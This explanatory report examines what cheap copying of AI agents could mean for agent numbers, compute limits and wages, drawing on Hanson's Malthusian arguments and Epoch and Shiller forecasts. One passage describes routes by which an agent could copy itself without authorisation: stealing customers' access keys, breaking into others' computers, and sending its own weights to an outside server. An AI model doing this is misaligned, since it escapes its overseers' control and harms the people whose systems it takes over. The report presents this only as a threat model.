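# What happens to a society when AI agents can be copied at almost no cost, and whether copying should carry conditions

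## What is a copy of an AI agent, and what does it cost?

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps with little human supervision. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The program gives the model a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Other software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Companies use agents to write software and run experiments, among other things.

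Because an agent is software, anyone who holds its files can start another copy, or thousands, without repeating the work that went into the first. That could change how many agents there are, what their work earns, which of their traits spread, and how much reason they have to cooperate with each other and with people. These possible effects have led to interest in conditions on replication, which are requirements that someone must meet before or after making a copy, such as getting a permit or posting a bond. Nobody has yet observed a society in which agents copy themselves freely, so most of the evidence on these questions is theory, simulation and analogy with human and animal populations. Figures for present-day costs and numbers of agents come instead from companies' own accounts and press reports.

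### The parts of an agent

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a theoretical study of how populations of agents grow or shrink, describes a working agent as a combination of model, memory, tools and computing power. The instructions are worth listing separately because people change them most often.

| Part | What it is | What happens to it in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The billions of numbers that training has set, which hold the model's general skills | The copy gets a duplicate file, or shares a set of weights that is already loaded |
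| Instructions | Text that gives the agent its role, goal and limits | Duplicates for free, and is easy to edit on the way |
| Memory | The record of the work so far, plus any notes and files the agent has saved | Duplicates if the person copying wants it; otherwise the copy starts blank |
| Tools | Access to other software, such as a browser or a payment account | The access duplicates, but what lies behind it does not: two agents with the key to one account share one balance |
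| Computing power | Chips and the electricity to run them | Does not duplicate; every running agent needs its own share |

An AI cannot run without computing power, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out as part of a legal argument in *How to Count AIs*. Until it has some, it is a file rather than an agent. Crawley and Tanaka build this requirement into their counting rule. Under that rule, stealing a model on a hard disk, copying its weights to another machine or acquiring more chips adds nothing to the population until the result is another active system that could itself help add more.

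Here, a copy is a new running agent that starts with the same model, and sometimes the same memory, as an existing one. An instance is any single running agent, whether or not others run the same model. A lineage is an agent and all the agents that descend from it by copying.

### Exact copies, modified copies and subagents

An exact copy starts with the same weights, instructions and memory as the original, but the two begin to diverge as soon as they do different work. Arbel and his co-authors open with an invented story, set in 2030, in which a household agent starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. All eighteen agents start out identical, but each has its own task and builds up its own memory, and the story centers on the legal question of whether they are one agent or eighteen. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a paper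 on the moral claims that conscious software might have, leaves open the related philosophical question of whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice.

Somebody who alters the weights, instructions or memory while copying an agent makes a modified copy. Rewriting the instructions takes a minute, but retraining the weights takes data, chips and skilled people. Either way, further copies of the modified agent inherit the change. They can also inherit anything the agent has learned on the job and written into its memory, which has no counterpart in human genetics.

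A temporary subagent is an instance that another agent starts for one part of a task and that ends when that part is done. Kimi K2.5, a model released in 2026, can direct up to 100 subagents on a single job, according to its developer (quoted by Arbel and his co-authors). A subagent is a short-lived copy if it runs the same model as the agent that started it, but not if it runs a smaller and cheaper one.

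Subagents make it harder to count copies of an agent. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system. By that rule, a Kimi agent running its maximum of 100 subagents counts as one, while counting every instance gives 101. Both counts are valid, but a rule that charged a fee per copy, for example, would need to specify which one applies.

### What it costs to make a copy, and to run one

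If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, its weights fill one terabyte. A network link that carries ten gigabits per second can transfer that file in about thirteen minutes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the copy costs $20 a month. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for copying to be expensive compared with training the original.

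One set of weights, loaded on the chips of a data centre, usually serves many agents at the same time. Starting another instance there means supplying its instructions and memory, perhaps a megabyte of text, which is a millionth of the size of the weights. The weights themselves don't have to be moved. Running the first copy at a new site requires a server with several AI chips, because a terabyte of weights does not fit on one of today's chips. Shulman and Bostrom likewise call exact reproduction easy and fast for software, provided the hardware is available.

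An agent's running cost is the price of its computing power and electricity per unit of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment published in April 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per agent per hour. At that rate, one agent costs $540 for a full day and nearly $200,000 for a year without breaks.

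Some of the $18,000 may have paid for the experiments rather than for the agents that designed them, and an agent with lighter work could cost far less, so the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, running an agent clearly costs much more than copying it. One hour of running costs about as much as storing the weights for a month. Turning one such agent into a hundred would cost almost nothing, but running them all for an eight-hour day would cost $18,000 at this rate.

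Running cost is thus the agent's equivalent of human subsistence, except that a person who goes without food for long enough dies, while an agent whose funding runs out only stops. Its files remain, and anyone who holds them can restart it a year later from where it left off.

### The comparison with a human child

Nearly all the time and money needed to produce a human worker is spent before that person starts work. Shulman and Bostrom remark that it takes nine months to produce a baby, whereas a copy of a fully developed digital mind could replace a deleted one immediately. Parents and schools then spend about two decades, and a great deal of money, raising the child until it can support itself. Children don't inherit their parents' skills, so a surgeon's daughter has to learn surgery from the beginning, while a copied agent has all of the original's skills from the start.

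When demand for some kind of work jumps, human societies have always had to wait years for more people to be trained. Copying a trained agent can cut that delay to minutes, as long as there are chips to run the copies on and someone willing to pay.

The comparison is less one-sided for upkeep. In 2020, Shulman and Bostrom forecast that the hardware for a digital mind would become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. An agent that costs $540 a day has not reached that point, since a person can live on much less. Comparing costs by the hour somewhat favors the human, because an agent can work around the clock and may finish more in each hour. In Anthropic's experiment, the nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

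### Who decides on copying today

Developers and users make nearly all the decisions to copy agents. A user who sets ten agents to work on ten tasks has made copies, probably without thinking of it as copying. The numbers are much larger inside AI companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The count comes from Anthropic and excludes agents on its other platforms and those run by its customers.

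OpenAI showed how fast a developer can scale up its use of agents. In September 2026, it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, published by International Business Times, reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related, easier problem, and that OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 on the main one for 88 hours. OpenAI did not have to recruit the additional agents or wait for them to be trained.

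The work required a great deal of computing. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on that problem alone. Interia's *Koniec 90-letniej zagadki?*, a Polish report, gives 10,000 as the peak number of agents, so the total was at most 880,000 agent-hours. Each agent therefore wrote an average of at least 148,000 tokens per hour, or around 110,000 words of ordinary English, the length of a long novel.

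Developers accept such bills because splitting a task among many agents gets more done in a given time, at least up to a point, as Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains. The article also reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other.

When agents start new instances, these are mostly subagents, created within limits a developer has built in and for a task a user has set. Crawley and Tanaka worry about copying outside such limits. An agent could steal customers' access keys to a model and use them to run more agents, or break into other people's computers and install a freely downloadable model there. It could also send its own weights to an outside server and start running there. They cite Anthropic's study of this last route, which used fictional test scenarios. A copy an agent made of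 itself in one of these ways would be an unauthorised copy, meaning one made outside the rules that govern copying.

A replication right is a legal permission for an agent to copy itself on its own initiative. Kimi K2.5 can do roughly this but has no right to, because the developer supplied the feature and can withdraw it. An agent with a replication right would not need a developer's or user's approval for each copy, and the copies could outlast the task that prompted them. The right by itself would be of little use to an agent that cannot pay for computing power, because its copies would be stored files that it could not run.

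### Cooperation in a single encounter

When many agents with different owners deal with one another, each will sometimes be able to gain by cheating. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two agents have agreed to swap data sets. Preparing good data takes effort, which an agent can avoid by sending a worthless file. Each must send its file before seeing the other's, and they will never deal with each other again. An agent cooperates by sending good data and defects by sending a worthless file. The points in the table represent whatever the agents or their owners want, such as money, computing time or, where copying is possible, the number of future copies.

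| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore scores higher for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each try to maximize their own score end up with 1 point apiece, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

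Game theorists call a state an equilibrium if no party can do better by being the only one to change its behaviour. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. A cooperative equilibrium is an equilibrium in which every party cooperates. Mutual cooperation in the table is not a cooperative equilibrium, because an agent that defects while the other cooperates goes from 3 to 5.

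Suppose that each agent posts a deposit beforehand and loses it if it defects. The deposit must be at least 2 points, the gap between 5 and 3, to remove the gain from defecting against a cooperator. With a deposit of 1.5 points, defecting still brings 3.5, which beats 3. At 2 points, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Above 2 points, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, since a defector gets less than 3 against a cooperator and less than −1 against another defector, where a cooperator would get 0. This assumes that somebody can detect the worthless file and trace it to whoever posted the deposit. In the story that Arbel and his co-authors tell, some of the agents involved had been gone for months by the time the investigators arrived.

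## How many AI agents could there be, and what limits the number?

If every agent, including each new copy, copies itself once in a fixed period, the population doubles each period. After t periods, N agents become N × 2^t. One agent that copies itself every ten minutes becomes 64 agents in an hour and nearly 17 million in four hours.

This growth lasts only until the agents run out of computing power. The maximum number of agents is K = C / c, where C is the total computing power available to agents and c is the computing power that one agent needs. If the world's chips could run 33 million agents, the population in the example would reach that limit in four hours and ten minutes. If they could run a hundred times as many, the population would keep growing for only a little more than another hour.

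Biologists often write limited growth as dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the growth rate in an empty environment. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and falls to zero as N approaches K. For agents, crowding would probably work through prices. As the chips fill up, renting one would cost more, and copies that earn less than they cost to run would stop. The speed of copying soon stops mattering, because once the chips are full, the population can grow only if C rises or c falls.

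### How many agents the hardware could run

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimated that the fast memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time if they use frontier models, the most capable ones available. With efficient open models, which anyone can download, the number is in the billions. The estimate, published in the report collection *Economic impact of AI*, is based on the supply of fast memory because an AI chip has to hold the model's weights and each agent's working text there.

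*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), published by Epoch AI, counts digital workers by the amount of work done rather than the number of programs running. It compares the number of tokens an AI company's models process in a day with the number a human worker gets through by reading, thinking and writing. The article gives a figure of 7 million digital workers, while its abstract gives tens of millions. Both figures apply only to tasks the models could already do.

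A head count also doesn't show how fast each agent thinks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a digital mind's speed takes close to double the hardware. If that holds, the company could instead run about 50 million copies at human speed.

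A developer that has just finished training a model already has much of the hardware needed to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has claimed that the resources used to train a model can run millions of instances of it, a claim that *Counting AGIs* discussed in 2024. This capacity is growing quickly, as the computing power used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

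### How fast the ceiling rises

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has doubled its capacity to supply them every ten months, or increased it by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to an Epoch estimate cited in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026). Each year, better software has also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third, according to an Epoch figure among the experts' comments in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025).

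If both trends continue and apply to agents generally, the number of agents of a given ability that the world's chips can run will grow by a factor of about 6.9 a year (2.3 × 3). Starting from 33 million at the end of 2027, this limit would reach 230 million a year later, 1.6 billion at the end of 2029 and 11 billion at the end of 2030, when there will be about 8.5 billion people. The limit would double in just over four months, while the human population, growing by a little under 1% a year, would take about eighty years.

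Prices have fallen even faster than the software figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on several kinds of benchmark. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins, so using them in the example would count some of the hardware progress twice.

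The example also depends on people accepting agents of a fixed ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. If everyone wants the newest model, and the computing power it needs triples each year while the supply of chips grows 2.3-fold, the maximum number of agents falls from 33 million to about 25 million in the first year. The best agents could therefore stay scarce even if the number of cheap ones grows enormously.

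Shulman and Bostrom claim that copying could compress population changes that would take humans several centuries into a fraction of one lifetime. They say growth can be explosive as long as new machines earn enough to pay for their own manufacture, until some other constraint stops it. Computing capacity could still grow substantially with much slower progress than their example assumes. In one of Shiller's more cautious scenarios, where improvement in chips slows down immediately, the world's AI computing power still grows about 7.5-fold between 2030 and 2050, without counting any gains from software. Growth almost stops only in his most pessimistic scenario, in which companies never improve their chips or make more of them per year, and computing power rises by about a third over the two decades.

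### How many would anyone want?

Even if there is room for 11 billion agents, people may not run that many. In a study published in January 2026 by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where he works, Shiller estimates the number of "digital minds". He uses the term for AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. They need not be conscious to count. This group is narrower than agents in general, since a coding agent with no lasting personality might not qualify.

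His first method starts from demand. He lists 17 uses in three groups:

- Social uses include virtual friends, tutors and therapists, virtual and robot pets, and robot nannies.
- Workers include personal assistants, virtual employees, researchers, robot laborers and military drones.
- What he calls actors include game characters, replicas of dead people, inhabitants of simulated worlds, and "free agents", which pursue their own goals without an assigned role.

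For nearly every use, he then guesses when a workable product will appear, how many potential customers there are, how quickly they will adopt it, what share will ever adopt it, how many units each will own, and what share of the products will count as minds. Each guess is a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible numbers of minds for each year.

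In the second method, Shiller takes a forecast of the world's AI computing power, assumes that some share of it goes to digital minds, and divides that share by what one mind needs. His moderate forecast for 2030 is 6.2 × 10²³ operations per second. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds, and each needs as much as a small language model writing 100 tokens per second (1.4 × 10¹² operations per second), 44 million could run at once.

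| Year | Demand, sum of medians | Demand, sum of high estimates | Supply, moderate forecast, 0.01% share | Supply, optimistic forecast, 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

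The medians are easy to misread because any use that is more likely than not to come to nothing has a median of zero and adds nothing to the sum, however large it might become. The median for virtual employees in 2050 is zero because Shiller thinks companies may well automate office work with software that has little personality or agency, but the mean is 1.26 billion. The means for all uses in 2050 add up to 12 billion, nine times the sum of the medians.

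The supply figures are no more certain. If a digital mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the figure of 44 million for 2030 falls to about 62,000. Shiller considers shares of computing power from 0.001% to 10% and admits that this range isn't particularly principled. His figures also assume that chips run at peak speed, which they rarely do.

Even so, he concludes that demand will usually be the limit. People have limited time for virtual friends, and he expects each friend to be active for about six hours a week. The chip capacity needed to run one friend continuously could therefore support 28 if their hours were spread evenly, and the capacity to run 44 million at once could support 1.2 billion. If customers wanted more, they could pay for more chips.

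This argument is convincing for companions, but much less so for work. Shiller thinks that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could absorb almost unlimited computing power. He mainly doubts whether the systems doing the research would count as minds, which doesn't affect a count of agents. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI reported in November 2026, and one reason is the growing use of agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users of its coding agent who are not software developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025.

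Whether demand or the supply of chips limits the number of agents first depends on the price of running them. At $22.50 an hour per agent, the rate in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, running 33 million agents for a year would cost about $6.5 trillion. That is more than the world's entire spending on information technology, which Shiller puts at roughly $5 trillion, so at this price demand would be the first limit. If the price fell 13-fold, the total would be $500 billion, and a chip shortage would be much more plausible.

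Free agents are the exception. Shiller expects few of them, because he sees no clear reason to build them. He adds that without regulation some might reproduce and become very numerous, a possibility his model leaves out. This omission matters because an agent with a replication right would not need a customer who wanted another agent. Its copies would only need to cover their running costs, and some of their income could come from other agents. If each agent financed more than one successor on average, the population would grow until it ran short of computing power or paid work.

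### What the experts expected

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind more strictly than Shiller did. It had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed.

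The median participant put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median estimates for someone creating one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050.

Caviola and Saad then asked the participants to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 and is a machine-learning system, and to estimate how many years later all digital minds together would have the welfare capacity of a thousand humans, a million, a billion and a trillion. The median answers were 1, 2, 5 and 10 years. These answers concern total welfare capacity rather than the number of minds, and a few minds with enormous capacities for happiness or suffering could reach the same totals. If every mind had a human's capacity, the medians would imply that the number of minds grows tenfold a year from a million to a billion and fourfold a year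 from there to a trillion. The 6.9-fold growth in the earlier example falls between these two rates.

Participants disagreed widely. Their mean estimate for reaching a billion humans' worth of welfare capacity was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The comments are perhaps more useful than the numbers. Several of the reasons participants gave for fast growth involve copying: duplicates are cheap, chips used for training can switch to running copies, and digital minds might want to replicate. One participant commented that runaway growth would likely be the dominant factor if digital minds may replicate themselves. Participants also named factors that could slow growth, including weak demand, shortages of capital and energy, government limits, and dependence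 on robots that are slow to build.

The trillion figure is hard to reconcile with the hardware forecasts. One comment estimated that a trillion minds would need 10²⁷ operations per second, using the same estimate for the human brain. In Shiller's moderate scenario, all the AI chips in the world provide about a thirtieth of that in 2050. The comment relied on better software to make up the difference. At the threefold yearly gains that today's models get from better software, this would take little more than three years, but nobody knows whether digital minds would benefit as much.

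### Could copies build their own hardware?

So far, the ceiling has depended on how much people and companies invest in chips. Holden Karnofsky argues that copying could change the pace of that investment. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, he considers simulated people who live on computers. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the last century. If people could be duplicated, he thinks it could double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits, because more workers would produce more research and goods, including the computers needed to run still more workers. Digital people could also operate faster than humans, or make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem and keep the one that worked best.

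Without such an acceleration, the growth in the worked example cannot last. Shiller estimates that around $100 billion was spent on leading AI chips in 2025. Performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so spending would have to rise by about 77% a year for computing power to keep growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, spending would pass $5 trillion, as much as the world now spends on all information technology, in less than seven years.

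Energy is a looser limit at first. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ operations per second on 2025 chips, for less than $100 billion a year. That much electricity is about 34 gigawatts, or enough for 34 data centres the size of today's largest, not counting cooling. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so by 2030 the same electricity would nearly cover his moderate forecast. But if computing power grows 2.3-fold a year and efficiency only 1.4-fold, electricity use rises by 64% a year. Starting at 1% of the world's supply, it would reach 100% in a little over nine years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, argues that current energy forecasts may leave out the demand from running large numbers of agents.

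Karnofsky answers that digital people could loosen these limits themselves by designing better chips and solar panels, and by directing robots that mine the metal and run the factories. The design work is more believable than the robotics, because agents can already do some research. The rest depends on robots that can do nearly all the physical work, and Shiller expects robots' abilities to remain limited for most of the decade to 2035. If the economy doubled every month, its output would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Mines, power stations and chip factories would have to expand at roughly that pace, but a single chip factory now takes years to build. Doubling every year is less extreme, and the supply of AI chips has recently grown faster than that, but it did so by drawing money, electricity and skilled workers from a much larger economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

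Karnofsky and Shiller also make different assumptions about demand. Karnofsky's digital people have wants, so each new one is a potential customer as well as a worker. Shiller's digital minds mostly serve humans, whose number barely grows and who eventually have all the virtual company they want. Agents that kept their earnings and spent them on more copies would be closer to Karnofsky's case, even if they felt nothing.

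## Would free copying push wages down to the cost of running a computer?

As long as a new agent earns more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to start another. But the more agents offer the same work, the less it pays, so copying should stop only when an agent earns just enough to cover its running cost. Humans who do the same work would then have to accept the same pay. Thomas Malthus made this argument about people in 1798. Its application to agents is still theory, since no labour market has yet filled up with copies.

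### Malthus's model, and how people escaped it

In Malthus's model, the number of workers can grow while the amount of land stays fixed. As the land fills up, each additional farmer adds less to the harvest, so wages fall. Families raise more children while wages are above subsistence, and hunger and disease reduce the population when wages drop below it. The population therefore settles at the size where wages just cover subsistence. A better plough raises wages only temporarily, because the population then grows until wages return to subsistence.

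*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial economy as Y = A × F(T, L), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land and L is labour. Technology barely improved then, so land was far more valuable relative to labour than it is today. In the industrial age the formula became Y = A × F(K, L), where K is machines, buildings and other capital. Unlike land, capital grows when people invest in it. Labour became the scarce input, and wages rose along with a 20-fold increase in output.

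This could happen because people reproduce slowly, which allowed output to outgrow the population. Even at its fastest, in the 1960s, the world's population grew by only about 2% a year. Birth rates also fell, first in parts of Europe and later in most of the world. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today, so higher incomes no longer lead to larger families.

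In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson suspected that low birth rates are temporary. If children inherit a wish for large families, through genes or upbringing, the descendants of people who have it will eventually outnumber everyone else. He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. Among humans this would take many generations, and he thought the economy was changing too fast for it to matter yet, but copying would remove that delay.

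### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson's paper is about uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. An upload has a person's wants, so it can judge for itself whether a copy is worth making. In his example, an upload works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but not her job or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

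The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the expected income falls to her minimum. Other lawyers gain nothing by refusing to copy themselves. A few uploads willing to copy themselves are enough to bring the pay of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest amount any of those uploads will accept, unless they can agree among themselves to hold back. Many lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person. Wages would fall more slowly in trades that no upload has trained for, because copies would first have to learn them, which they could do with a loan.

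In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson split the resulting wage into three parts:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + entry premium

The entry premium is the extra pay needed to get two capable competitors into the same line of work. Without it, nobody would pay to train a rival to the first agent in the field, and that agent could then set its price without competition.

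The more copies of an agent there are, the less each has to earn to cover the cost of training. Suppose training an agent as a tax adviser costs $10 million and the training is out of date after a year. With 1,000 copies, each has to earn $10,000 that year on top of its running cost, but with a million copies, each has to earn only an extra $10. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, points out that developers can also pick their best system and copy only that one.

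Talent would therefore no longer command high pay. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* argues, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that the most skilled copies can be as plentiful as any others, so wages would reflect the cost of training but hardly any other difference between workers. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### The argument in numbers

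In a simple model of an economy, output is 10 × √(L × R), where L is the number of agents and R is a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. R is 100, and each agent costs 1 to run. In a competitive market, an agent's wage equals what one more agent would add to output, which here is 50 ÷ √L. The rest of the output goes to the owners of the resources.

| Agents | Output | Wage | Left over per agent after running cost | Income of resource owners |
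|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 500 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1,000 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,500 |

With 100 agents, each new copy earns five times what it costs to run, so copying continues. It stops at 2,500 agents, because another copy would earn less than it costs to run. By then, the wage has fallen by 80%, but output and resource owners' income have both grown fivefold.

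A person who does the same work as an agent and needs 3 to live can support herself on her wage until there are about 278 agents. When there are 2,500, she earns 1 and needs another 2 from somewhere else. Each unit of resources now pays its owner 25, up from 5, so she could make up the difference by owning 0.08 units, less than a thousandth of the total. If she owns nothing, her wage alone won't support her, even though the economy is five times as large as before.

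This calculation does not depend on how fast agents are copied. Getting from 100 agents to 2,500 takes about 4.6 doublings, so the wage reaches 1 in between four and five years if the population doubles once a year, and in about 45 minutes if it doubles every ten minutes. Hanson made the general point in *Re: overpopulation - more* (1998), a mailing-list message. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested that the outcome must depend heavily on the technology, since an upload might need a costly supercomputer or fit into something the size of a grain of sand. Hanson answered that such differences affect how many uploads there are at first and how much hardware each one needs, but that wages end up at subsistence in every case.

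An agent's wage must settle slightly above its running cost, because whoever pays for a copy has to recover the cost of making it over its working life. For humans the gap is large, because someone has to pay for two decades of upbringing. Copying an agent already costs so little that making it cheaper would barely lower the wage, although a fee on each copy could raise it.

Other changes matter more. If the running cost halves, copying continues until there are 10,000 agents, each earning 0.50. Doubling the stock of resources supports 5,000 agents, each still earning 1. A technology that doubles output from the same inputs supports 10,000 agents, also at a wage of 1. As in Malthus's model, progress supports a larger population at the same wage.

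### Wages while chips are scarce

The example assumes that anyone can run another agent for 1. If there were only enough chips for 100 agents, and each agent brought in 5, people would bid up the price of computing power until running an agent cost 5. The wage would equal the running cost from the start, but both would be 5 instead of 1, and the chip owners would keep the extra 4. The wage would fall to 1 only as manufacturers built more chips.

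Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues on similar grounds that economists should treat agents as a way of turning computing power into work, rather than as extra workers who cost nothing. For tasks that both people and agents can do, Zhu derives a maximum human wage of λ × k × r, above which employers would use agents instead. Here r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours needed for one hour of an agent's work, and λ is the number of agent-hours needed to match one hour of human work.

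Zhu assumes chip rents of $2 and $5 an hour, one chip-hour per hour of work, and values of λ from 0.5 to 2. This gives a wage ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a frontier model. For simple tasks that a small model can handle, the ceiling is 5 to 20 cents an hour. The inputs are illustrative guesses based on 2024 and 2025 prices. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment cost about $22.50 an hour, which at equal productivity would put the ceiling at more than twice Zhu's highest figure.

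Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how wages change as computers get cheaper. In the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, and labour is the sum of human work and the work of machines that can replace it. At first such machines cost too much to be worth buying, and human wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth buying, investors keep adding them until another one earns only the normal return on its price. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, so if that price halves every two years, wages do too.

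With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before this point and by 45% a year after it, doubling output every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, so output per worker falls. The 45% figure assumes that computer prices keep halving on schedule while the economy grows at a rate no country has ever sustained, so it is far less certain than the direction in which wages move.

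Hanson also considers work that only humans can do, such as personal service that customers value because a human provides it. If such work keeps a 5% share of the economy, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it. In a more detailed version of the model, computers take over jobs one at a time. Each job they take over makes the people in the remaining jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. This reversal can be quick. Under one set of assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years. If the model is right, rising wages in the early years of AI are weak evidence of where wages will end up.

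### Can technical progress keep wages up?

Technological progress has outpaced population growth in human history, and it might outpace copying too. In the worked example, keeping the wage at 5 while the number of agents grows from 100 to 2,500 would require technology to become five times as productive, raising the 10 in the formula to 50. More generally, productivity has to rise with the square root of the number of agents to keep wages steady. If that number grows 6.9-fold a year, the rate at which the hardware limit rises if recent trends continue, productivity has to grow about 2.6-fold a year. In rich countries it has usually grown by one or two per cent a year. Agents that do research could speed up that growth a great deal, but the gap is very wide.

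The requirement is less severe if factories, roads and power stations multiply along with the agents, because each agent then has as much equipment to work with as before. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an Epoch AI analysis, Barnett (2025) examines when this would be enough. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He sees a risk that, in the short term, AGIs will multiply much faster than the equipment they need. Doubling the American rail network, for example, would be a monumental project. Still, he finds it plausible that faster innovation will keep wages up for many years after AGI is widely used.

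He doesn't expect this to last. Even 1% annual growth in productivity, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so innovation has to slow down at some point. Land and energy would then limit the economy as land did before the Industrial Revolution, and wages would fall even if investment in equipment kept pace with the number of AGIs. If all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below human subsistence for long, because the workforce would shrink. But if AGIs used less energy than a person for the same work, wages could stay below that level. AGIs could also compete with people for land, since land used for computers can't be used for crops.

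Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses rather than results of his model. In making them, he allows for laws that protect human jobs, for customers who prefer to deal with humans, and for a period when people don't trust AGIs to manage things.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a formal model that supports much of this reasoning. In the model, automation first raises wages, then lowers them as machines displace workers. Enough investment in capital can prevent the fall, but when the model includes a fixed input such as land, wages eventually decline anyway.

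Land and energy might not become scarce for a very long time. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computing power grows without limit and AGI can do all work if it has enough of it. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Workers as a group still earn more in this model than they did before AGI. A group of them could always withdraw to an AGI-free zone and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay.

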